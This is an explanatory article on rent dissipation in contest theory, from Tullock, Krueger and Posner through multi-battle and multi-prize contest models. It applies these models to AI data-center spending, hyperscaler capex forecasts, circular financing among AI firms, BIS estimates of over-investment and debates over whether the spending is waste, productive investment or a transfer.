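# Rent dissipation in the commercial frontier AI race and data-center spending

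## What is rent dissipation, and when does a contest produce it?

Rent dissipation is the loss of a prize's value to the combined spending of those competing for it. Economists developed the idea to explain the costs of monopoly and lobbying, but it applies wherever several parties spend money to win the same prize and the losers cannot recover what they spent. A handful of companies are now in roughly that position, spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, data centers and research, each hoping to lead in artificial intelligence. If the lead is worth some fixed sum, the value that remains is that sum minus what all the competitors spent, including the losers.

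In economics, a rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. For an AI company, it is the profit from holding a leading position, above a normal return on capital. The dissipation ratio is the contestants' total spending divided by the value of the prize. At a ratio of 0.8, the contestants together spend 80 cents for every dollar of the prize's value.

### How the idea arose

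Economists used to measure the cost of monopoly by the sales that high prices prevent. They treated the extra money paid by customers who keep buying as a transfer, because the monopolist gains what those customers lose. On that measure monopoly looked nearly harmless. Arnold Harberger put the loss for the United States in the 1950s at about 0.1% of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. Gordon Tullock, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted 2008), started from results like this one, which he thought suspiciously small. They left out the cost of fighting over the transfer. When a burglar steals a radio, the radio only changes hands, but the prospect of theft also leads burglars to spend hours working and neighbors to buy new locks, and those are real costs.

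The name "rent seeking" came seven years later, from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licenses. When a government caps imports, a license to import is worth money, and people compete for it. They may do so through bribes and trips to the capital, but also through ordinary investment. If officials hand out licenses in proportion to factory capacity, a firm may build more plant while its existing plant stands idle, because added capacity brings more licenses. In Krueger's formal model, workers leave farming to compete for licenses until the average return from doing so falls to the farm wage. The lost output is then about equal to the value of the rents. She estimated rents at 7.3% of national income for India in 1964, and rents from import licenses alone at about 15% of gross national product for Turkey in 1968.

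These figures give the size of the prize. The economist David R. Henderson points out that Krueger did not estimate what share of the prize people used up in competing for it. Tullock himself later thought, tentatively, that spending on rent seeking in democracies was not very large.

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), Richard Posner explicitly assumed full dissipation. If anyone can try to become a monopolist, firms will keep spending until the expected profit from trying is zero. In his example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. Someone who studies only the winner will see a large profit and miss the $900,000 spent by the nine losers. Using Harberger's inputs, Posner estimated the social cost of monopoly at about 3.4% of gross national product, compared with 0.1% without this assumption. He did not trust the figure,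 because Harberger had inferred monopoly prices from high profits, and in Posner's theory the competition for monopoly uses up those profits.

Tullock, Krueger and Posner all expected competition to consume the whole rent. In the strategic models that followed, beginning with Tullock's in 1980, competition usually consumes only part of it.

### The Tullock contest

In Tullock's model, n firms compete for a prize worth V. Firm i spends xᵢ, and its chance of winning is

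pᵢ = xᵢʳ / Σⱼ xⱼʳ

where the sum runs over all the firms. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 1 a firm that spends twice as much as a rival has twice the rival's chance; at r = 2 it has four times the chance. One can also read pᵢ as a share of the prize, which suits a market that several firms end up dividing. The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, goes through a known equivalence with patent races: if each firm's chance of a breakthrough at any moment is proportional to its investment, and the firms are very patient, the race reduces to a Tullock contest with r = 1.

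Each firm chooses its outlay to maximize its expected profit, V·pᵢ − xᵢ. Write S for the sum Σⱼ xⱼʳ. The firm stops where one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of expected winnings:

V · r · xᵢʳ⁻¹ · (S − xᵢʳ) / S² = 1

The firms are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which all of them spend the same amount x. Then S = n·xʳ, and S − xʳ = (n − 1)·xʳ. Substituting, the powers of x cancel down to a single x in the denominator:

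r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, so x = r(n − 1)V / n²

Multiplying by n gives the total outlay, r(n − 1)V/n, and dividing by V gives the dissipation ratio:

r(n − 1) / n

In an invented example, five firms compete for a prize worth $1,000 billion, with r = 1. Each firm spends 4/25 of the prize, or $160 billion, so total spending is $800 billion and the ratio of spending to prize is 0.8. A one-in-five chance at the prize is worth $200 billion, so each firm expects to net $40 billion. If the prize doubles to $2,000 billion, each firm spends $320 billion and the total doubles to $1,600 billion, but the ratio is still 0.8. In this model, very large total spending is not by itself evidence that firms are dissipating an unusual share of the prize, because they may only be spending more because they think the prize is large.

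Some of the rent survives because each extra dollar a firm spends adds less than the one before, and the firm stops when the marginal dollar breaks even. In the example, the last dollar a firm spends brings in just one dollar, but its average dollar brings in $1.25. In Krueger's and Posner's models, workers or firms keep entering until the *average* return has fallen to cost, so the disagreement is largely about entry. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, Posner's ten firms would each spend $90,000 instead of $100,000, for a dissipation ratio of 0.9. The ratio is 0.5 with two firms and approaches 1 as the number of firms grows without limit, so if only a few firms can afford to enter a market, they keep part of the rent.

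### When the outlay consumes the whole prize

Greater decisiveness (a higher r) raises the ratio of total spending to the prize, as more entrants do. With five firms and r = 1.25, each firm spends $200 billion for a chance of winning worth $200 billion, and the ratio reaches 1.

Above that point, the formula no longer gives an equilibrium. At r = 1.5, each firm would spend $240 billion for a chance worth $200 billion, so any firm would do better to spend nothing. But if every firm spent nothing, one firm could win the whole prize by spending a dollar. At this r, there is no equilibrium in which all five firms spend the same fixed amount. In general, such an equilibrium exists only if r is no greater than n/(n − 1). Above that limit, identical firms that all follow the same strategy must randomize how much they spend.

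The limiting case, with r infinite, is the all-pay auction, in which the highest outlay wins and everyone pays. No predictable outlay is safe here either, because a rival can beat it by a dollar. With five firms, each draws its outlay at random in equilibrium, with probability (x/V)^(1/4) of spending less than x. A firm that spends x then beats all four rivals with probability x/V, so its expected winnings equal x. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) describes the general result that the contestants' expected profits are zero and their expected outlays add up to the prize.

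| Decisiveness (five firms, $1,000 billion prize) | Outlay per firm | Total outlay | Expected net per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | $80 billion | $400 billion | $120 billion |
| r = 1 | $160 billion | $800 billion | $40 billion |
| r = 1.25 | $200 billion | $1,000 billion | 0 |
| All-pay auction | $200 billion on average | $1,000 billion on average | 0 |

Spending varies widely around the averages in the last row. Half the time a firm in this auction spends less than $63 billion, while the winner spends about $556 billion on average and gains about $444 billion, at the losers' expense. Total spending in a single auction can be well above or below the prize, but on average it can't exceed the prize, because a firm that expects to lose money can stay out. This assumes that firms calculate correctly, but people in laboratory all-pay auctions often bid more in total than the prize is worth.

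### What else changes the ratio

The derivation above assumes that the amount of money spent determines a firm's chance of winning. Suppose instead that computing power does, and that its cost rises with the square of the amount a firm buys. The ratio then halves, from 0.8 to 0.4 in the five-firm example, because firms run into steep marginal costs early. It still does not depend on the size of the prize, though in some other models it does. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, study a contest with a very large number of entrants, where performance is effort plus luck and the best performers win. With quadratic costs, their ratio rises in proportion to the prize. They conclude that a big enough prize pushes it above 1, but that conclusion is hard to accept for identical entrants who are free to stay out, since all of them would expect a loss.

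Steeper costs do not always reduce the share of the rent that is wasted. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) studies people who take costly actions to prove their quality, such as job applicants collecting degrees. With a standard cost function, making signaling harder raises the cost of each unit but reduces how much people signal, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the wasted share does not change.

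**The order of moves.** So far, all firms have chosen their spending at the same time. Hinnosaar lets them choose in turn, each seeing the total spent before it. An early firm has a reason to spend more because this discourages later firms from spending. They cut back by less than the early firm added, so the total rises. With five firms and r = 1, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9587, and it would take 24 firms moving at once to reach about the same level. In the $1,000 billion example, Hinnosaar's equations imply that the first firm spends about $440 billion and the last about $40 billion. The first firm earns the most, but its profit is only about $19 billion, less than half of what each firm expected when they all moved at once. With two identical firms, the order makes no difference. The model also lets each firm choose only once, which is a strong restriction for companies that can revise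 their budgets every year.

When a contest runs through a long series of smaller battles, the competitors often spend less than the prize is worth, because the firm that falls behind gives up. Its chance of winning no longer justifies the expense, and the leader, facing little resistance, can spend less too. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this discouragement can preserve part of the prize's value however long the contest runs. In the paper's two-player tug-of-war, a player wins the prize by getting a set number of battles ahead. Even as that number grows toward infinity, total spending stays below the value of the prize by a fixed fraction. The same holds for best-of-K contests. In both, an early win counts as much as a late one, so the advantage it gives doesn't fade.

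If the prize instead goes to the first player to win K battles *in a row*, the result reverses. One loss now erases a lead, so the player behind keeps fighting, and for large K the players' spending uses up almost the whole value of the prize. Deng and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Dissipation is nearly full if and only if leads are transient, meaning that each player almost certainly reaches a point where its expected payoff from the rest of the contest is close to zero. In such a contest, a player who is nearly beaten recovers and brings the other close to defeat.

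They apply the condition to an incumbent and a challenger in a market where the technology sometimes shifts. Each shift reopens the competition on terms that strongly favor the incumbent, so the challenger might need several wins before the incumbent gets one. Over enough rounds an upset is almost certain anyway, and the two firms together spend nearly the full value of the final prize. Their examples are Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster. For AI, this means that how long a lead lasts matters at least as much as the number of firms. If being ahead with one generation of models makes it easier to stay ahead with the next, the theory suggests that laggards will drop out and some of the rent will survive. If each generation reopens the race, it suggests nearly full dissipation, even with only two firms.

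### Private loss and social waste

All of these ratios measure what the contestants give up, which can be much more than what society loses. Tollison (2012) explains in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that transfers become social costs when people spend real resources to capture them. Posner had already identified several ways in which a contestant's spending might not be wasted. A bribe only moves money, although people may then spend real effort on getting the job that attracts bribes. When contestants bid up the price of scarce inputs, part of their outlay is extra profit for the suppliers. Some spending also produces something that others value, as when airlines that could not compete on price spent their profits on better service, or when someone funds an invention in the hope of a patent.

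So the $800 billion in the example could be anything from pure waste to no waste. Spending that dissipates a private rent is a social loss only to the extent that it uses real resources and produces nothing of value to anyone. If an AI company pays $30,000 for a chip that cost $10,000 to make, including the supplier's normal return, the other $20,000 is a transfer to the supplier. Making the chip used $10,000 of real resources, such as labor, silicon and electricity, and whether that was a loss to society depends on what the chip was used for.

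## How much are firms spending, and how much of it do contest models call excess?

Five American companies do most of the spending on AI infrastructure: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. People in the industry call them hyperscalers, after the size of their data centers. Their capital expenditure (capex) is their spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the figures below from company filings and forecasts.

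| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2026 row comes from the companies' own guidance, except for Microsoft, which gives none for the full year. Microsoft's figure is the midpoint of a range that analysts compiled. No company has issued guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that row from leases, customer commitments and revenue targets. For example, Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

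These totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 is used as a baseline for ordinary business, about $600 billion of the 2026 forecast is growth since then. The totals also leave out other companies that build AI data centers. Adding Elon Musk's xAI and four "neoclouds", which rent out AI computing power, raises the 2025 total by about $38 billion, to $419 billion. Oracle's figure excludes chips that its customers supplied or paid for in advance.

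The spending forecast for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US GDP, while telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because some of the companies' spending takes place outside the United States.

### How well does the race fit a contest?

Contest models assume that losers don't get their outlay back. Data-center spending fits this assumption only in part, since a company that falls behind can still rent out or sell its chips and buildings. If firms expect to recover half of every dollar, each dollar costs them 50 cents, so they spend twice as much. In the earlier example of five firms competing for $1,000 billion with r = 1, total outlay rises from $800 billion to $1,600 billion, of which they recover $800 billion. Their net loss is still $800 billion, or 80% of the prize. Capex therefore overstates what firms lose, but resale value doesn't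 make the contest any less wasteful for them.

Executives at Alphabet and Meta have said they fear falling behind more than overspending. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in moving too slowly. Both men had investors to reassure, but the fear is plausible for companies with a large existing business to protect. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs.

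Fear of this kind raises V, because spending depends on the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gains $1,000 billion and every loser forfeits $500 billion of existing business, firms compete as if the prize were $1,500 billion. Five firms then spend a total of $1,200 billion, more than the winner gains, and each expects to end up $440 billion worse off. Quitting would be worse, because it costs a firm $500 billion. The usual result that total spending can't exceed the value of the prize holds only if firms can quit at no cost.

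The *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggests that firms are racing partly because they expect only a few players to dominate. If several firms can share the market, they have less reason to spend. Derek Clark and Christian Riis extended Tullock's model in 1996 to contests with several prizes. With r = 1, their model implies that five firms would spend a total of $800 billion competing for a single $1,000 billion prize, $675 billion if it were split into two equal prizes, and about $522 billion if it were split into three. Customers who spread their business among suppliers also lower r, because a lead in capacity then wins less of the market. If the firms that share a market compete on price, the prize V also falls.

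The number of contestants, n, is hard to count because some of the companies are allies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) groups the industry into two blocs, with Microsoft behind OpenAI, and Amazon and Google behind Anthropic. With r = 1, two contestants would together spend half the value of the prize, and five would spend 80%. But two is too low, because this grouping leaves out Meta and xAI, and Google also competes with Anthropic through its own models.

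Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months, which shortens the time a leader can profit from its lead. If a lead earns $200 billion a year, the prize is worth $1,000 billion when the lead lasts five years and $200 billion when it lasts one, ignoring interest. In the five-firm contest, total spending should then fall from $800 billion to $160 billion, while the ratio of spending to prize stays at 0.8. Fast followers can also raise that ratio by adding contestants and by making leads transient, the condition under which Deng and colleagues found nearly full dissipation.

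Quick imitation threatens the labs more directly than the cloud companies, which can earn money by running open models for their customers. But *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) argues that it threatens the cloud business too, because open models run on standard software and Chinese companies could export complete systems, including the chips, at state-supported prices.

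If firms can spend only what they can raise, competing for a prize of nearly infinite value doesn't imply that they waste all of it. For example, if five firms can each raise $200 billion and the prize is worth $100 trillion, all of them spend their limit, and together they use up 1% of the prize. Some people argue informally that the AI race is an all-pay auction for a near-infinite prize, so no outlay is too large. Without such limits, expected total spending in an all-pay auction equals the prize, so their argument implies near-infinite spending. Actual spending could fit the argument if firms are already spending everything they can raise, but then the argument no longer implies that they waste the prize.

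In the all-pay auction, also, only the highest spender wins anything, so Oracle, which plans to spend $65 billion against Amazon's $200 billion, would get nothing for its money. Its plans make sense only if a smaller outlay can still earn something, which means a much lower r. The all-pay auction describes the race among frontier labs better, but only if a narrow lead in capability would let one lab take the whole market and keep it.

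### The BIS model

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) builds a contest model for the AI boom, in which AI firms compete for a few dominant positions and the winners take most of the market's revenue. The paper cites, among other works, Clark and Riis's multi-prize contest and earlier research on companies that invest early to keep rivals out.

The firms commit capital before they know how productive the technology will be. Committing early gives a firm a head start, so each has a reason to rush. The firms pay partly with debt and partly through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from that supplier. The boom can continue if the technology proves highly productive, but if it disappoints, revenue falls short and firms have to sell assets. AI hardware has few other uses, so it sells at fire-sale prices, and the losses grow with the firms'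 debt. A failure at one firm can then spread to those that invested in it, lent to it or sold to it.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, so about one third of their spending is excess. If demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall, firms invest about three times the efficient level, and about two thirds of their spending is excess. Those shares of the $755 billion forecast for 2026 would be roughly $250 billion and $500 billion, although part of the $755 billion isn't for AI.

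In a pure Tullock contest, by contrast, almost all spending is excess. The prize is the same size however much firms spend, so the efficient level of spending is close to zero, just enough to decide who wins. The efficient level is higher in the BIS model because investment creates some of the value that firms compete for. The model's figure of 1.5 compares spending with that efficient level, so it is not a dissipation ratio, which compares spending with the prize.

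### What is the efficient level?

A model much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's shows why demand and the choice of benchmark matter so much. Five firms build computing capacity and divide the market's revenue in proportion to their investments. If they invest X billion dollars in total, their combined revenue is 20√X billion dollars. Quadrupling capacity only doubles revenue, because the price falls as capacity grows.

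The firms' joint profit, 20√X − X, is highest at X = 100, when they invest $100 billion, take in $200 billion and keep $100 billion. But each firm also gains by taking revenue from the others. If firm i invests xᵢ, its profit is

(xᵢ / X) · 20√X − xᵢ = 20xᵢ / √X − xᵢ

It stops investing when another dollar brings in exactly one dollar more:

20/√X − 10xᵢ / X^(3/2) = 1

With five identical firms, xᵢ = X/5, so the condition becomes 18/√X = 1 and X = 324. The firms invest $324 billion, 3.24 times the amount that would maximize their joint profit, and that profit falls to $36 billion. Less elastic demand makes the overinvestment worse because new capacity then lowers the price more and adds less to total revenue, so more of a firm's gain from expanding comes from its rivals.

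Many users would have paid more than the market price, and the firms' revenue leaves out that extra value. In this example, the total value to users, including what they pay, is 40√X. Subtracting the cost of the investment gives 40√X − X, which is highest at X = 400, or $400 billion. The $324 billion that the firms invest is 19% below that level, even though it is more than three times the efficient level when only the firms' profits count. Spillovers, which are benefits to others that a firm can't charge for, would raise the best level further.

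The figure of 1.5 depends heavily on what the benchmark includes. Rungcharoenkitkul describes over-commitment relative to the technology's "social returns", which suggests a broad measure. *Progress and peril* (2026), the BIS annual report chapter that applies the same model, uses a narrower one. It defines the sector's net economic surplus as revenue minus capex and debt service, which leaves out spillovers and any gain to users beyond what they pay. If the 1.5 rests on a similar measure, it shows that firms are investing more than is good for the sector, but not necessarily more than is good for society.

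The BIS economists calculate this surplus for total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter's figures for 2025 through 2027 alone total about $2.2 trillion. The surplus shrinks as competition pushes capex higher, and can turn negative in adverse scenarios. In the scenario where AI disappoints, productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships between cloud companies and labs dissolve, and indebted firms sell assets at fire-sale prices.

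In the small model, heavier investment leaves firms more exposed to such a shock. If revenue turns out to be half the expected level after the firms have already invested, they break even on an investment of $100 billion but lose $144 billion on an investment of $324 billion. These figures exclude the effects of debt and fire sales, which the BIS model adds.

### Debt, circular financing and the risk of a bust

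*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* sets out a payback test in which each year's AI revenue has to cover capex divided by the useful life of the assets, plus running costs and the cost of capital. With an assumed life of five years and a 10% cost of capital, the $755 billion in capex for 2026 would require about $227 billion a year in revenue before the companies pay for power or staff. A company spending defensively may invest despite expecting to fail this test if it expects to lose more by holding back.

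Until recently, the large companies could pay for their data centers from their earnings. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected the investment to outgrow operating cash flow. Firms would then have to borrow more, increasingly from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. By June, the BIS economists reported that capital spending was outpacing the five hyperscalers' earnings and free cash flow, and that some of the companies were issuing debt. Oracle is the most stretched, with a 2026 capital spending forecast of $65 billion that nearly equals its fiscal 2026 revenue of $67 billion. In February it announced $50 billion of financing for the next year's construction.

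Debt can also make firms compete harder. If an indebted company's gamble succeeds, its shareholders keep the gain, but if it fails badly, its lenders bear part of the loss. James Brander and Tracy Lewis made this argument in a 1986 paper that *The AI investment race* cites. The argument applies better to neoclouds and perhaps Oracle than to Alphabet or Microsoft, which could absorb large losses without defaulting.

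Who bears the loss also depends on the contracts. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centers that other companies build for them, under long contracts with exit clauses. A hyperscaler that loses the race can use such a clause to shift part of its loss to the building's owner and the owner's lenders. According to the BIS economists, the terms are often poorly disclosed, and borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

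In a circular deal, a cloud company invests in an AI lab, and the lab spends the money on computing from that company. If the lab spends a $10 billion investment on computing that costs $6 billion to provide, the investor has acquired a $10 billion stake for $6 billion and also reports $10 billion in sales. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that this arrangement weakens the usual pressure to control costs. An ordinary venture investor wants a young company to spend less on infrastructure, but a cloud company earns a margin on that spending. More spending on training then helps justify a higher valuation for the lab in the next funding round, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's valuation rose from $4.1 billion in April 2022 to $15 billion after Amazon first invested in September 2023.

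The larger valuations since then may reflect sales more than this cycle, and circular deals can have ordinary business reasons. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, point out that such deals help firms secure scarce inputs and make sense when a company's suppliers know more about it than outsiders do. Frost and colleagues also found that other AI firms provided 55.2% of the investment that AI firms received from 2021 to 2025. Of the deals in which one AI firm invested in another, only 16.1% also involved a supply relationship between the two, but those deals made up 46.4% of the total value.

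It is less clear how much of the promised money firms owe. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* separates signed or filed contracts from announcements, letters of intent and analysts' totals. It lists Oracle's five-year, $300 billion agreement to supply OpenAI with computing as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. Widely quoted totals of more than $800 billion for all the interconnected deals mix commitments of very different legal strength. A weak commitment costs the buyer less to abandon, but the supplier may already have borrowed and built to meet it.

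If a large lab fell short of its revenue targets, a cloud company could lose both money on its stake in the lab and expected sales to it. The cloud company might then cut its own orders for chips and construction, which would hurt suppliers that had also borrowed to expand. Rungcharoenkitkul finds in a network analysis that one firm's failure can spread this way, especially when a few firms dominate the network.

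In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks to financial stability moderate. The BIS expressed more concern in its annual report in June. Private credit funds that lend directly to companies had quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, and the cost of insuring some AI companies' debt against default had begun to rise.

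## Is the spending waste, productive investment or a transfer?

High spending alone doesn't show whether firms are fighting over a fixed prize or creating something new. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identifies conditions under which a rent-seeking contest gives firms the same incentives as a research tournament or a patent race. Under those conditions, firms lobbying for a license and firms racing to patent a drug can spend the same amounts for the same reasons. Everyone else gains different amounts from the two contests, but the firms have no reason to take that into account.

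### A contest that enlarges its own prize

Spending on AI may both win a share of the market and make the market bigger. Chung (1996), in *Rent-seeking contest when the prize increases with aggregate efforts*, added this possibility to Tullock's model. In a simple version with invented numbers, the prize is a + bX, where X is the firms' total outlay. The amount a is there whatever they do, and each dollar they spend adds b. With r = 1, firm i's profit is

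(xᵢ / X)(a + bX) − xᵢ = a·xᵢ / X − (1 − b)xᵢ

The firm therefore acts as if it were competing for a fixed prize a, with each dollar of outlay costing only 1 − b. It stops spending where

a(X − xᵢ) / X² = 1 − b

With n identical firms, xᵢ = X/n, which gives

X = a(n − 1) / (n(1 − b))

If a is $1,000 billion, n is 5 and b is 0.5, the firms spend $1,600 billion. This raises the prize to $1,800 billion and leaves them $200 billion. They would have shared $1,000 billion if none of them had spent anything, so the race costs them $800 billion. They lost the same amount in the original five-firm example, where spending added nothing to the prize. When spending is more productive, the firms spend more, and the extra spending offsets the whole increase in the prize.

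Now suppose that each dollar of the firms' $1,600 billion in spending also creates a spillover that benefits other people. If the spillover is 50 cents per dollar, other people gain $800 billion, which cancels the firms' loss. If it is 60 cents, they gain $960 billion and society has a net gain of $160 billion. With no spillover, society loses $800 billion.

Chung's own model assumes diminishing returns to spending. He proves that with r = 1, firms always spend more than the amount that would maximize their joint profit. At that amount, a little more spending barely changes the joint profit but gives the firm that spends it a larger share. If r is low enough, firms spend less than that amount, because extra spending wins a firm little market share and most of the growth in the prize goes to its rivals. In the earlier model with revenue of 20√X, this happens when r is below 0.5. Chung calls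 the amount that maximizes joint profit the social optimum, but this benchmark leaves out users' gains.

### The case for productive investment

Companies that invest hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expect a return. Wachter and Wachter use this assumption to infer how much more productive the companies think AI has become. In their model, firms add capital until another dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. The amount of capital they want rises in proportion to productivity.

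The calculation starts from the $155 billion of capital spending in 2022. If AI capital loses 25% of its value each year, that spending would have maintained a stock of $620 billion. The $2,452 billion spent or forecast for 2024 through 2027 would replace what wears out and raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times its old level. For the investment to break even, productivity in the AI sector must have risen 2.7-fold too. Even without further jumps in productivity, that increase would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from the tasks AI can perform, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7% over ten years.

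The 2.7-fold increase is what managers must believe, and they could be wrong. The model also treats the AI sector as a single investor with no rivals. If Meta builds a data center to take customers from Google, Meta's expected gain looks like higher productivity in the model, although much of it comes at Google's expense, which economists call business stealing.

Wachter and Wachter raise this problem themselves. They repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor, and find implied productivity increases from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But a company that expects to take over its rivals' customers has a reason to invest heavily even if the technology hasn't improved, so this calculation doesn't separate productivity from business stealing. As a rough correction, suppose firms invest 1.5 times the efficient level, as in the BIS baseline. Putting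 only the efficient part of the investment into Wachter and Wachter's formula lowers the implied productivity increase from 2.7-fold to 1.9-fold. If firms invest three times the efficient level, the increase is about 1.2-fold. The formula could also understate the productivity increase, because cautious managers, or firms restricting capacity to keep prices high, would invest less than productivity justifies.

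The other argument for calling the spending productive is that it can have spillovers, or benefits to other firms. In a 2013 study of American companies, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found that a firm's research helps others working on similar technology but takes business from those selling similar products. The first effect was larger, and they estimated that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm paying for it. That result supports spending on AI research more than spending on data centers, since rivals learn little from data centers that run models for customers.

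AI research seems to spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. People with such a card can soon use abilities that the leading labs spent heavily to reach first, and they pay little more than the cost of electricity.

Users also gain from falling prices. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people pay in the market.

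Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline, with AI providers' quality-adjusted prices falling by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models reason at length and so use more computing for each task. Lower prices also don't always benefit society. Society saves resources when a provider finds a cheaper way to run a model, but if the provider is selling at a loss, its investors are paying part of its customers' bills.

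*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in that growth probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so the small effect so far is weak evidence about what the data centers will eventually produce.

### The case for waste

If five labs each spend $10 billion to train nearly identical models, four of the five training runs add little to what AI can do. The duplication still has some value, because competition between the models pushes prices down and separate teams may find different methods. It occurs mainly in training, since computing that serves customers does work that someone asked for, even if a rival could have done it.

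The split of a lab's computing between training and serving therefore matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, along with revenue of $16.286 billion, about 1.8 times as much. The total doesn't show how much went to each use. If most of the expense was for serving customers, costs will rise with sales and the profit on each sale is modest. If most of it was for training, serving is very profitable, and much more of the spending could be duplicating rivals' work.

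**How long chips last.** Even useful chips may lose their value before they repay their cost. Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate corresponds to a useful life of four years. Some evidence from the rental market points to a longer one. In November 2025, Michael Intrator, chief executive of the neocloud CoreWeave, told CNBC that the company's A100 chips, released in 2020, were fully booked. He also said that a batch of H100s, released in 2022, had come off contract and rented again at 95% of the original price. But Intrator has an interest in chips holding their value, and shortages support the price of old ones. A year later, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

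Heavy use of old chips doesn't prove that they were a good investment. A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. To recover the full cost in five years, before interest, the owner needs about $8.5 billion a year in revenue. But once the center is built, the owner is better off running it than closing it as long as it brings in more than $0.9 billion a year. Chips could therefore stay fully booked while earning a small fraction of what their buyer expected. Rental prices are better evidence because they show whether income is holding up.

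On the payback assumptions used earlier, capex of $755 billion in 2026 requires about $227 billion a year in revenue, before power and staff costs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was about $33 billion annualized. Comparing the two is too harsh, because Anthropic is only one lab, and the hyperscalers also use their data centers for search, advertising and other customers. Much of the capacity they are paying for in 2026 also isn't open yet. On the same assumptions, the $381 billion they spent in 2025 requires about $114 billion a year.

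Anthropic's finances look better than the usual picture of AI labs burning through cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates from the company's share-sale filing that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its cash flow in the first half was a positive $3.9 billion, and a reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as the company's value rose.

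The danger is in what Anthropic has promised to spend. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower estimate, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third-quarter rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, even $567 billion would take about 14 years to spend, so the plans assume much more growth. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time.

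Investors lose money if revenue falls short of the cost of capital, but society may still gain if users get much more value than they pay for. High revenue doesn't prove that society gains, because some of it may come from businesses that AI displaces, and their lost profits would count against the gain.

### What earlier booms left behind

Railroads and fiber-optic cable are the usual examples of investment that ruined its backers but benefited others. Many railroads went bankrupt in the 19th century, as did many telecommunications companies after 2000, but later owners bought their tracks and cables cheaply and used them for decades. The bankruptcies transferred wealth from the first investors to those later owners and their customers. The waste was in duplicate routes and in capacity that sat idle for years.

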